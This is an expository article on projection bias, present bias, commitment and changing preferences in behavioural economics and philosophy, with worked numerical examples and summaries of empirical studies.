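Spending more today lowers the pleasure a person will later get from any given amount and makes her want additional spending more. Both effects are reasons to start low and let spending rise. A person with projection bias underestimates both, so she plans to spend too much early and leaves too little for later. In the extreme case where α is 1, she plans to spend the same amount in every period.

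When she plans again in period 2, her higher habit stock has changed her tastes more than she expected, so extra spending looks more valuable to her than before, both now and later. The increase is larger for period 2 because she had planned to spend less then than in period 3. That puts her period 2 spending closer to the level she is used to, where a higher habit adds most to the value of extra spending under standard utility functions. She therefore moves some spending from period 3 to period 2.

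In a small example, income is 90 over three periods, v is the natural logarithm, and the habit stock starts at zero and then equals the previous period's spending. With α at 0.5, the amounts are as follows.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 10.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 |
| Her plan in period 1 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 48.8 |
| What she does | 14.0 | 28.6 | 47.4 |

She ends up with 7.6 less for the last period than would have been best. Most of the shortfall was already in her first plan, and only 1.4 comes from breaking that plan.

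The overspending result holds whenever the best plan does not begin with breaking an old habit. Loewenstein and colleagues prove the result about revising the plan only for three periods, and conjecture that it holds for more. That result also requires v to have a positive third derivative, which is true of the utility functions economists normally use.

If the person can also decide how long to work, a growing habit makes income more valuable to her than she expected. In their 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues give an extreme example of a person who has an α of 1, will live for 60 years, and earns $1,000 for each year she works. At first she plans to retire after 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later she plans to work for 29 years, then for 30, and she ends up never retiring. However, the published paper cites evidence that real people predict their retirement dates fairly accurately,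 although this may be partly because so many people retire at the same few ages.

Addiction raises the same problem with higher stakes. A new smoker may underestimate how much smoking will harm her later and how strongly she will crave it. The second error is worse, because it lets her start with a sincere plan to stop. But projection bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among high-school students who already smoked more than a pack a day, 68 percent predicted they would still be smoking in five years, and 80 percent were still smoking at least half a pack a day. These students knew what craving felt like, so Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that overconfidence about willpower also contributes. The students may also have answered just after a cigarette, when quitting looked easy.

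### Buying things that last

The appeal of a tent varies from day to day. Someone who forecasts correctly will hardly care how she feels about camping on the day she is in the shop, because she will use the tent on many other days. In the model, the tent lasts D days, its average daily value is m, and its value on the day of the visit is m₁. To keep things simple, she can't use it on the day she buys it. Its true value is D × m, but she perceives

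D × m + αD(m₁ − m)

The second term is the error, which is positive on days when she is keener than usual and negative on days when she is less keen. If she gets only one chance to buy, projection bias may therefore lead her to buy a tent she shouldn't or to pass up one she should buy.

Suppose the tent lasts 100 days and costs $120. Half of all days are keen days, when camping appeals to her and the tent is worth $2, and the rest are dull days, when it is worth nothing. Its true value is $100, so she should not buy it. If α is 0.4, she values it at $140 on a keen day and $60 on a dull day, so she has a 50 percent chance of buying it on a single visit. If she visits on up to five separate days, that chance rises to 97 percent, because she will buy it on the first keen day.

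If the price is $80, she should buy. On a dull day she wrongly refuses, but she can come back, and over five visits her chance of missing out is only 3 percent. Repeated chances make her less likely to miss a tent she should buy and more likely to buy one she shouldn't, because she can reverse a refusal for free but usually can't do the same with a purchase. If the shop took back the $120 tent for a full refund, she would return it on the first dull day, when it seems worth only $60. If returning it cost her more than $60 in postage and trouble, she would keep it even on a dull day.

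Owning the tent also makes it harder to give up, an example of the endowment effect. The 2002 draft applies the equation to this effect by assuming that people feel the pleasure of gaining an object or the pain of losing it for one period and then get used to the change. With projection bias, they expect part of that feeling to last. The bias therefore raises both buying and selling prices and widens the gap between them by a factor of 1 + α. So even if the endowment effect reflects a real dislike of losing things, people act on that dislike more strongly than it warrants. Buyers who don't foresee this attachment may also overestimate how willing they will be to return a purchase under a money-back guarantee.

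A buyer will also overvalue a new possession, even on an average day, if the pleasure it gives her fades more than she expects. With things that people grow to like more over time, the error reverses and they buy too little, which may be why some sellers offer free trials.

Loewenstein and colleagues think that projection bias helps to explain sales hype, one-click shopping and the sale of memberships. In data from three New England health clubs, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members paid $17 per visit on a monthly contract and $15 on a yearly one, when they could have paid $10 each time. The members may have expected the enthusiasm they felt on joining to last, or, as DellaVigna and Malmendier think, they may have predicted their enthusiasm correctly but overestimated their self-control. If they expected their enthusiasm to last, laws that let customers cancel a purchase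 within a few days help, because they give the enthusiasm time to pass and give salespeople less reason to encourage it.

### Tests outside the laboratory

The weather is useful for testing the durable-goods result because it changes tastes and nobody chooses it. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They looked at returns because cold weather might increase orders simply by reminding people that they need a coat. If customers who order on very cold days overestimate how much they will want a warm coat later, they should return more of their orders. When the temperature on the order date was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was 3.95 percent higher.

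That is a modest effect for a large difference in temperature, but it is hard to explain if people order coats only for the winter ahead. Estimating α from returns also requires knowing how much the weather changes a coat's value to its owner.

Cars are expensive, and buyers can rarely return them. Meghan Busse and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, analysed more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles depended heavily on the weather at the time. Projection bias fits this finding well, since someone who buys a convertible on a sunny day may overestimate how much she will enjoy it in winter. But sunshine might also draw attention to a folding roof, whatever the buyer predicts about her later tastes. Busse and colleagues consider both explanations.

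Buchheim and Kolaska studied advance online orders for an outdoor cinema, where only the weather on the night of the film affects the visit. They found that the weather at the time of ordering still influenced sales. Projection bias could explain this, but they name two other possible explanations. Customers may expect today's weather to continue, which would be a mistake about the weather rather than about their own tastes, or good weather may make the pleasant side of an outdoor film more noticeable.

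Craving provides a clearer example. In a study by Louis Giordano and colleagues, people addicted to heroin who were receiving maintenance doses of buprenorphine, a substitute drug, chose between extra buprenorphine and extra cash, to be received at a visit five days later. Loewenstein and colleagues report that those who chose just before their dose valued the extra drug almost twice as highly as those who chose just after it. Both groups would be in much the same state at the later visit, so the difference must come from how they felt when they chose.

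Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) tested whether people foresee forming a habit. They paid some people to go to a gym and asked participants to predict how often they would go once the payments had stopped. The payments created a habit worth about as much as a $0.40 subsidy per visit, which participants did not fully predict. Participants also expected to go much more often than they did. Projection bias can explain why they underestimated the habit, but their overestimate of attendance looks more like a failure to foresee their own lack of self-control. The two errors seem to have partly cancelled out.

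Tiredness changes tastes within hours. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants, over seven weeks, how many dull transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They report that participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when asked right after a bout of work than when asked before it. Learning how boring the job was can hardly explain this, since participants did it so often.

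People make the same mistake about others. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) asked workers how willing they were to continue a tedious task, some while fresh and some after many rounds. A separate group, who had also worked on the task, guessed the workers' answers. The guessers projected their own current tastes onto the workers, even though the difference in tiredness was obvious.

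Together, these studies make it very likely that α is above zero for several kinds of state. They are much weaker evidence of its size, because sales, returns and task counts also depend on how strongly the state affects utility.

### Why people abandon their plans

Projection bias can make someone break a plan even if she learns nothing new, has no trouble with self-control and would want the same thing throughout if she predicted her tastes correctly. She based the plan on a wrong forecast of her tastes, and that forecast changes with her state. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, stress that choices can be inconsistent over time even when the underlying preferences are consistent, and they list distorted forecasts among the possible reasons people favour the present.

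In the 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues show that wrong forecasts don't make people abandon their plans if their state changes the utility of all options by the same amount. A student may start smoking with a plan to quit at graduation and badly underestimate how much smoking will harm her health. If she correctly predicts her craving, she will still quit on time, because poor health makes her life worse whether or not she smokes the next cigarette. If she underestimates the craving, she may keep smoking, because the craving makes the next cigarette more attractive compared with going without.

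*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) describes a case in which the broken plan does no harm. Anna is studying for an exam. Each hour is worth 3 to her, and the unpleasantness of studying rises steadily, reaching 1 after one hour, 2 after two hours and so on. She should stop after three hours. Her α is 0.5, so before she starts she expects the unpleasantness to rise only half as fast as it will, and she plans to study for six hours. After two hours she has cut the plan to four, and after three she stops. She mispredicted how unpleasant the later hours would be, but she stopped at the right time because she always knew how unpleasant studying was at that moment.

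If Anna had bound herself to her plan in the morning, she would have been worse off, because six hours bring a net benefit of 0 (18 − 18), compared with 4.5 (9 − 4.5) for three hours.

Her mistakes become harmful when other decisions depend on the forecast. With two assignments to do one after the other, she might spend five hours on the first because she expects to spend five on the second, and then give up on the second after three. Tasks rewarded only on completion cause a different problem. Suppose an application needs six hours of such work and is worth 11. The effort totals 18 in the same units, but at the start it looks like 9, so a student with Anna's bias begins. After about 50 minutes, the remaining effort seems to exceed 11 and she stops, having gained nothing. Kaufmann shows that when such a task runs over many days, she may give it up every evening and resume it every morning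 when she is rested. Even someone with a very small bias can do almost all the work this way and still not finish.

### Telling projection bias from present bias

Like projection bias, present bias (the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate) leads them to save less and work less than they planned. Researchers can't distinguish the two biases from a record showing only that someone fell short of her plan, but they can with several other kinds of data.

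One way to distinguish projection bias from present bias is to keep the date of consumption fixed and vary the state in which people decide. A cold day gives a customer with projection bias a reason to order a warmer coat for next week, but present bias alone gives her none, since she won't wear the coat today. The hunger, buprenorphine and catalogue studies all use this comparison, which works best when something outside people's control sets their state.

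Researchers can also keep the state fixed and vary the date. Augenblick and Rabin made both kinds of comparison. Participants wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks if the work was immediate than if it was due on any later date, which is evidence of present bias. The difference between their answers before and after work is evidence of projection bias. Claudia Cerrone and co-authors, in a paper accepted in May 2026, also use a work experiment, but they estimate present bias and people's awareness of it, for both effort and money, rather than α.

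Whether a person saves more or less than she planned can help distinguish projection bias from present bias. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a person with projection bias saves less than she planned while her wealth is growing, but more than she planned while it is shrinking, because in that case she underestimates how well she will get used to a lower standard of living. A person who is unaware of her present bias saves less than planned in both cases, so the prediction for shrinking wealth is the more useful one to test.

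Commitment has opposite effects in the two cases. A binding deadline would help a student who keeps putting off a worthwhile essay, as Kaufmann notes, but holding Anna to six hours would hurt her. Whether to offer such a student a way to commit therefore depends on which problem she has. The type of purchase gives a weaker clue. Loewenstein and colleagues think present bias better explains eating too many crisps, where the pleasure is immediate, and projection bias better explains an unwise tent purchase.

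### Limits of the model

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too simple. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting what she would want if she were thirsty and what she would want if she were addicted, although she has often been thirsty. It also rules out the possibility that full people predict hunger well while hungry people can't imagine being full. The draft contains a more general definition that relaxes this assumption, but a model with a different α for every pair of states would be harder to test.

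The assumption that people are unaware of their bias is also too strong. Many people know not to shop on an empty stomach, and some make it a rule never to buy a car on their first visit to a dealer. The equation leaves out such rules, so it may overstate the harm. But someone could know about her tendency in general and still make the mistake each time.

Experience seems to teach people little about how ownership changes preferences. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues had participants make offers for objects that other people owned, with feedback after each of five rounds. The first offers were too low, because the buyers underestimated how attached owners become, and they rose towards the most profitable level. When the experimenters brought in a new object of similar value, the offers started too low again, because the buyers had learned what to offer for the first object without learning why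 its owners valued it more. Giving buyers a mug of their own to keep before they started worked much better than feedback, according to the 2002 draft.

Karen Dynan looked for habit formation in household spending on food and found none. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that people may form habits but fail to plan for them. In their model, a person with an α of 1 spends exactly as she would without habits. Because this is possible, a lack of habit in spending data is not evidence against either habits or projection bias. The sharper test is whether people revise their plans in the direction the model predicts.

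Loewenstein and colleagues treat projection bias as a pure error but allow that it may sometimes offset another error. For example, people who overestimate the misery of paralysis may drive more carefully, which helps if they also underestimate the risk of a crash. But the researchers see no reason to expect such errors to cancel out more often than they add up.

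## Indulging, resisting or shaping a preference one expects to have

A person who forecasts her later tastes perfectly still has to decide what to do about them. She indulges a preference she expects to have if she chooses now so as to satisfy it later, whether or not she approves of it now. Loewenstein and Angner name both steps in the title of their 2003 chapter, "Predicting and Indulging Changing Preferences". A traveller who books a lake holiday because she expects to want one in the July heat is indulging a later preference. A student who turns down a career in finance because she expects it would make her care chiefly about money may predict her later preference just as well, but she refuses to indulge it.

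Resisting a preference one expects to have can look like failing to predict it. A smoker who has no cigarettes in the house tonight may have failed to foresee his craving, or he may have thrown them away because he foresaw it. Indulging a preference, in this sense, need not involve luxury. For example, someone indulges a preference by turning down a party because they expect to want a quiet Sunday sorting tax receipts.

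### Ignoring the change, planning around it or committing against it

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who are free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it, even if their means and desires turn out as they expected. He concluded that they generally won't, because of how they weigh future dates. If Strotz gives extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, that weight stays the same as the day approaches. But if he gives the date little weight because it is far away, the weight rises as it gets closer, and his old plan may no longer look best.

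Discounting by distance doesn't make a person change her plans if the rate is constant, so that a date t years away gets the weight kᵗ. In 1956, she gives 1957 and 1958 the weights k and k², and in 1957 she gives them the weights 1 and k. Either way, 1958 counts k times as much as 1957, so she will divide money between the two years the same way whenever she decides. Strotz proved that no other pattern of discounting by distance guarantees this.

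A person with any other pattern may fail to notice the conflict and so keep making plans and breaking them. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift. If she does notice, she may commit by removing some later options or attaching a penalty to them. Or she may follow what Strotz calls consistent planning, rejecting every plan she would not carry out and choosing the best of the rest.

Strotz's examples of commitment include Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest, joining the army, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, which meant giving up interest he could have used. He expected people to regret such commitments sometimes, because someone who never wanted to escape would not have needed to commit.

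The finance student expects a change in what she wants rather than in how much weight she gives to different times, but she can respond in the same ways. If she ignores the change, she takes the job and plans to leave for teaching after five years. If she commits, she signs away most of her later salary to a charity, so that staying will have little appeal. If she plans consistently, she accepts that she would never leave finance, and compares teaching now with a whole career in finance. She then uses her later love of money to predict what she would do, but doesn't indulge it, because she still ranks the two careers by what she cares about today.

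### Present bias and knowing about it

Economists usually describe the conflict between plans and actions with two weights, β and δ. *Four Days Later in Cincinnati*, a paper on tests of hyperbolic discounting, traces the formula to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. In terms of utility today (u₀), tomorrow (u₁) and so on, it reads:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

The weight δ reduces utility by the same proportion for each day of delay. The weight β applies a single reduction to all utility after today, however long the delay. A person discounts at a constant rate if β is 1 and has present bias if it is below 1.

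Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and the effort of an exercise class lowers a person's well-being by 6 on the day, while the benefit raises it by 10 the day after. The day before the class, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so both are halved. The class is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and she plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full, so the class is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 and she stays at home. With the same benefit, she will plan to go and then stay at home whenever the effort lowers her well-being by between 5 and 10.

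A naive chooser believes that she will carry out whatever she plans today, while a sophisticated chooser correctly predicts that she will stay at home. Suppose each has to sign up the day before, either for this class or for a shorter one with an immediate burden of 2 and a later benefit of 5. When they sign up, the long class is worth 2 and the short one 1.5, so the naive chooser signs up for the long class and then misses it. The sophisticated chooser uses consistent planning. She knows that on the day the short class will be worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so she signs up for that one and goes.

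If the gym offers to fine people who sign up and don't come, the sophisticated chooser can do better. An immediate fine worth more than 1 to her would get her to the long class, so she would never have to pay it. The day before, she would give up as much as 0.5 for this arrangement, because she then values the long class by that much more. The naive chooser would pay nothing for it because she expects to go anyway.

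But self-knowledge doesn't always help. Suppose there is only the long class, on Monday and again on Tuesday, and no fine. On Monday, the sophisticated chooser knows that she will skip Tuesday's class. Monday's class alone is worth −1 to her, so she skips that too. Attending both would be worth −6 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × 10 = 1 to her on Monday and 10 − 6 + 5 = 9 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she would still have 10 to enjoy. Consistent planning therefore leads her to skip both classes, even though on all three days she would rather attend both than neither.

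Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes this as a general weakness of consistent planning when people discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply at first and then more gently. He also doubts that people reason like a series of players in a game, each predicting the next. He prefers the model that he and Richard Thaler published in 1981, in which a far-sighted "planner" and an impulsive "doer" conflict at the same moment. On this view, the gym member still wants to exercise on Monday morning, but she also wants to stay in bed, so getting up takes willpower. Shefrin argues that the evidence collected since 1981 favours this model.

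### Rational addiction and costly temptation

Strotz treats a foreseen preference as a threat to today's plan. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) instead describes a person who foresees a craving completely and plans for it. Their smoker discounts at a constant rate and knows how smoking will change her. Past smoking builds up a stock that lowers her well-being but makes the next cigarette worth more to her. She starts only if the pleasure outweighs the later harm and the expense of feeding the craving. If she starts, she budgets for the cigarettes she will crave and smokes them as planned. She would never pay to restrict her later choices, because she doesn't expect to make any that she now opposes.

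Such a smoker should cut down this year if the government announces a tax for next year, because each cigarette now will make her want more when they are expensive. But a sophisticated smoker with present bias also looks ahead, so cutting down after the announcement would be evidence of foresight, not of a lack of inner conflict. In the survey of light smokers at high school, far more were still smoking five years later than had thought they might be, which is hard to reconcile with complete foresight.

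Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005) starts from a person's choices among menus, the sets of options from which she will choose later. In standard theory, an extra option can't make a menu worse, because she can ignore it. But if she prefers a menu with only a salad to one with a salad and a burger, and thinks the longer menu is no better than a burger alone, she evidently expects to eat the burger.

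In their 2001 model of self-control, an option can do harm even if she resists it. Each option has a value u, by which she ranks options when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation value v. The value of a menu is:

W = max(u + v) − max v

Each maximum is taken over the options on the menu. She chooses the option with the highest u + v, and this takes more self-control when the alternatives are more tempting. Suppose the salad has u = 10 and v = 1, and the burger has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only the salad is worth 11 − 1 = 10. If the burger is there too, she still chooses the salad, by 11 to 9, but the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6. She eats the same meal, but having to resist the burger lowers the menu's value by 4. If the burger's v were 9, she would eat it, and the menu would be worth 4, the same as a menu with only the burger.

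A smaller menu can therefore be better for her even if her present and later selves don't disagree. Suppose someone puts her savings into an asset that she can't spend until next year. On the usual account, her present self gains and a later self, who would have liked to spend the money sooner, loses. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that she may instead rank her options the same way throughout. She would most like to save with the money out of reach, then to spend it, and would least like to save it while it is within reach. Locking the money away would then be good for her in every period. They have also proposed temptation more generally as an alternative to present bias that keeps preferences consistent over time. Either account can explain why she buys the asset and why she would otherwise have spent the money, so we can't tell from her choices which is true.

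### When a broken plan is evidence of inconsistency

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that systematic changes of plan are much weaker evidence of time inconsistency if people learn something about their own tastes between the plan and the choice. Many experimenters have taken such changes as proof. One of the paper's examples is the Amsterdam snack experiment, in which about 50 percent of people ordered a healthy snack a week ahead but only about 20 percent took one on the day.

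People can order fruit in advance and switch to crisps on the day even if they are perfectly consistent and have no present bias. Suppose that on the day one person in five feels overfed and values fruit 5 units more than crisps, while the others value crisps 1 unit more than fruit. Someone who doesn't know in advance how she will feel should order fruit, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know and the other 62 percent do, then the 38 percent and a fifth of the 62 percent order fruit, which is about 50 percent of everyone. On the day, only the overfed 20 percent still want fruit, so about 30 percent of people switch from fruit to crisps and nobody switches the other way.

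The example is contrived, since it needs a minority who want fruit five times as much as the majority want crisps. But Read and van Leeuwen recorded which snacks people chose and not how much they wanted them, so their data can't rule it out.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version for choices along a scale, such as how much work to do today, where people like an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. Even if researchers know exactly how a person ranks the options in advance and how often she has each later ranking, they can reject consistency only if she first prefers A to B and later always prefers B to A. If she sometimes still prefers A, A may matter enough to her on those occasions to justify choosing it in advance. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans that found such a complete reversal.

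Estimates of β have the same problem. In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a job on each of two dates, but when the first date comes they decide, on average, to do 45 percent of it then. The same data fit a β of 0.15, 0.82 or 8.17, depending on what people learn between making the plan and the first date, and on how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. A β of 8.17 would mean giving extra weight to the future.

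People may still be inconsistent even if theory allows that they are consistent, so it matters how much tastes vary from day to day. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger had people plan and revise their food choices on two occasions. People's tendency to switch to less healthy food on one occasion was only weakly correlated with their tendency to do so on the other (0.2 to 0.33). Strack and Taubinsky calculate from this that lasting differences between people explain 4 to 11 percent of the variation in these revisions. Passing tastes and new information could explain much of the rest.

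The published version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), concludes that researchers can identify time inconsistency when they can put a price on the options, and so measure how much people care. Suppose someone would pay $1 a week ahead to have fruit instead of crisps. On the day, four times out of five she would pay $1 to have crisps instead, and one time out of five she would pay $5 to have fruit. Her average value for fruit on the day is 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. If she were consistent and knew these odds, she would have offered only 20 cents in advance.

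This method works only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she is hungry, which is more plausible if the sums are small and she pays them later. Augenblick and Rabin come close to meeting these conditions in their experiment with transcription tasks, where they asked how much work people would do for money paid later. Their evidence of present bias is therefore stronger than the evidence from snacks. Even with prices, a gap may come from a forecasting error such as projection bias.

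### Do people bind themselves?

Paying to give up an option seems to be better evidence of inner conflict than breaking a plan, because a consistent person who faces no temptation has no reason to pay and would often be worse off without the option. In the imaginary snack experiment, someone who doesn't know how she will feel does better by 0.8 on average if she is free to switch to crisps than if she has to eat the fruit.

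Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't commit more often. He suggested that they are unsure of their later tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, found that both reversals and demand for flexibility were widespread in an experiment run over several dates. The rarity of commitment is therefore weak evidence that people are consistent. People who don't realize they are inconsistent will also see no need to commit, and according to Strack and Taubinsky, studies that estimate people's awareness of their inconsistency typically find that it is only partial.

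People may also accept a commitment by mistake. Mariana Carrera and colleagues, whose 2022 work Strack and Taubinsky cite, warn that such mistakes can make consistent people look inconsistent. Take-up is better evidence of inconsistency when it goes along with other signs of conflict. In an experiment on the timing of work, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Sprenger found that people whose estimated β was lower wanted commitment more.

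In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues used brokerage data and experiments to compare people's plans for taking financial risks with their later decisions. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they cashed in their gains early and kept taking risks after losses. More people were willing to start taking risks if they could commit to their plan, as one would expect if some of them foresaw that they would otherwise abandon it.

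People sometimes commit themselves in advance to enjoying more. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, asked travellers at an airport to choose the prize they would receive if they won a lottery. One prize was a luxury, such as a massage or a cruise, and the other was cash of equal or greater value. The cash ought to be more attractive, because a winner who wants a massage can buy one. But across 15 such choices, a median of 24 percent of people chose the luxury.

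A few people will choose any prize over a larger amount of cash, out of carelessness or to save themselves a shopping trip, so Kivetz and Simonson compared luxuries with necessities. When the alternative was $80 in cash, 25 percent of people offered a $70 massage or facial took it, but only 9 percent of those offered $70 of grocery credit did. Yet when people chose between the groceries and the massage or facial, 63 percent took the groceries.

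Kivetz and Simonson argue that some people choose the massage because they expect to spend any cash on bills and want to stop themselves. They are indulging themselves in the ordinary sense, but in the sense used here they are resisting the sensible preference they expect to have later. Participants' own accounts support this explanation. Of 40 women who chose a spa treatment over cash in a hypothetical lottery, 83 percent wrote something to the effect that it would force them to enjoy themselves or that they would spend the cash on necessities. In another test, asking people to predict how they would use each prize raised the share who chose a cruise over its value in cash from 14 to 24 percent.

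People were more likely to choose a luxury over cash when the lottery draw was further away. In a real lottery, 36 percent chose an $80 spa treatment over $85 in cash when the draw was 14 weeks away, compared with 18 percent when it was a week away. Most people chose the cash in both cases. In hypothetical lotteries the difference went the same way but was not statistically significant. As in the example of the exercise class, people find it hard to carry out a plan, but here the plan is to indulge themselves.

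*Repenting Hyperopia* points out that research on self-control tends to assume that people are too short-sighted. Chazen Global Insights' *Let Them Eat Cake* (2007) reports Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan's finding that indulging now and then reduces long-term regret. If so, someone who commits to prudence may later wish she had resisted her preference for it.

### Approving or disapproving of what one will want

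Someone who agrees to pay a fine if she skips the gym may not mind that she'll want to stay in bed, as long as she doesn't act on it. Other people don't want to have the later desire at all. They have a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) describes an unwilling addict who wants the drug and also wants to be rid of that desire.

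We can test whether the finance student has such a preference by imagining that she will do the same job for the same salary whatever she comes to care about. If she would still rather not become a person who cares chiefly about money, she disapproves of the preference itself and not only of its consequences. The traveller has no such preference. In January she would rather go to the beach, but she has nothing against preferring lakes in July.

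A man who is about to become a father loves his long days at work and finds small children tiresome, but he expects to want to spend every evening with his own child, and he is glad of it. Before the birth he moves to a job with shorter hours, which he would not choose based on his present tastes. He and the student both expect a large change, and both may be right about it, so a good forecast alone would not explain why he indulges the later preference and she refuses to. They act differently because he approves of the preference he expects to have and she does not approve of hers.

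Second-order preferences vary in strength, and other considerations can outweigh them. A man may wish he cared less about football and still buy a season ticket because he knows how much he will enjoy the matches. Approval can change too. After ten years in finance, the student may be pleased to have become so interested in money. Whether her present disapproval should settle the matter then depends on which self has authority, and predicting her later approval more accurately would not resolve that.

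### Cultivating a taste

A person who commits in advance will still have the later want but be unable to satisfy it, whereas a person who can change the want removes the conflict. Strotz supposed that most people are born giving the near future so much weight that they don't keep to their plans, and that parents and social pressure teach them to be thrifty. In some people, he thought, this training replaces the original weights, so they never need to commit themselves. Others learn only to act as if they had different weights, and occasionally lapse into a binge or a shopping spree.

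The gym member could make either of two changes so that she no longer needs a fine to attend the long class. The class gives her a benefit of 10 the next day and takes effort that she weighs at 6. She will attend if her β rises from 0.5 to anything above 0.6. If her β stays at 0.5, she will attend once she dislikes the effort less and weighs it at under 5.

Practice can cause the second kind of change, as when people acquire a taste for coffee. The effect may be small, as it was when Acland and Levy paid people to go to the gym.

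Cultivating a taste can mean accepting displeasure now for pleasure later, and present bias can lead people to put it off. Suppose someone wants to learn to like olives and could eat one a day for the coming year. Each of the first ten will give her 2 units of displeasure and each one after that 1 unit of pleasure, so the pleasure outweighs the displeasure after the thirtieth. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, she would prefer to start tomorrow. Waiting reduces the displeasure she expects by 1, because the first unpleasant olive then counts half as much, and reduces the pleasure by only 0.5, because she will eat one fewer pleasant olive at the end of the year. She will make the same comparison tomorrow, so if she is naive she may keep putting it off for most of the year.

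Other people can also shape a person's tastes. Gibbs (1997), in *Predisposing the Decision Maker Versus Framing the Decision*, outlined three studies that changed choosers' mental state without changing how the choice was presented. One of them altered preferences for ambitious consumption by manipulating what Gibbs calls consumption energy. The paper's subtitle calls the method a "consumer-manipulation approach", and a seller could use it on customers who never asked to have their tastes changed.

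The olive eater had a second-order preference, because she wanted to acquire the taste before she had it, while such a customer had no view on the matter. Afterwards, both may be equally pleased with the new taste and equally keen to satisfy it, so their later satisfaction is poor evidence of whether they would have chosen the change.

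## Arguments for following the present self or a later one

The finance student still has to decide whether to follow her current preferences or the ones she expects to have later. Philosophers have defended both answers, and each leads to good choices in some cases and bad ones in others.

### Which utility function?

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, tells people how to choose when they are unsure what will happen. For each act, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

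V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world, P(s | a) is how likely she thinks s is if she performs a, and U is her utility function. She should choose the act with the highest V. The formula takes only one utility function, but Pettigrew (2018) points out in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that someone whose values will change has different ones at different times, and that the theory does not specify which to use.

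In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can either train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. The conservation job would let her make more of her own decisions and suits her present values better. But she knows that people often take on values that fit their work. Suppose her present utility function assigns 7 to the conservation job and 4 to the police job, but after some years as a police officer it would assign 7.5 to the police job and 3 to the conservation job.

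One might reply that Aneri's present utilities already include how much she cares about her later values, so she has only one utility function to use. Pettigrew accepts this if utilities only represent her preferences among acts. But if they measure how much she values things, her values do change, and she still has to work out how much the later ones should count in her decision.

It also matters whether the choice itself causes the change in preferences. Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay an extra £50 into his pension and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He will lose his taste for roller coasters whether or not he pays, so he has only one set of later preferences to consider, and if he follows them he will keep his £50. Aneri has two possible sets, because her values will probably stay as they are if she takes the conservation job. Following her later preferences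 would not help her choose, because each job would leave her preferring that job.

### The case for present preferences

The argument for choosing by present preferences has three premises:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if it serves something she wants.
2. Only what she wants now can give her a reason now.
3. It is rational for her to do what she has most reason to do.

On this view, a person's later preferences matter only because they help her predict what she will do, and because she may now want her later self to get what she will want then.

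The second premise is the controversial one. Its defenders say that practical reasoning means finding ways to achieve one's ends, and that ends someone has given up or not yet adopted are not hers. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs takes this view of decision theory and holds that people should use their current utilities. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* defends the similar claim that an agent has a reason to do something if and only if it fulfils a current desire or is a means to fulfilling one.

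A harmless change of taste seems to refute the premise. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to bring a tub on Friday and asks which flavour. The answer is obviously chocolate, even though the person prefers lemon when asked.

Defenders of present preferences can explain this, because on Monday the person already wants to enjoy Friday's ice cream, and the flavour is only a means to that. Pettigrew agrees that the person's fundamental preferences haven't changed, and compares the case to choosing between £10 and $10 when the exchange rate will have reversed by Friday. Pettigrew's brother jokingly made the opposite mistake when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

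But this explanation works only if the person cares now about what she will enjoy later. Thomas Nagel described someone who wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will no longer want one by then. The second premise seems to give him a reason to get one, but Nagel thought that acting on it would clearly be irrational. Derek Parfit objected more broadly that our future reasons have authority over us now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, partly agrees, accepting that they sometimes do.

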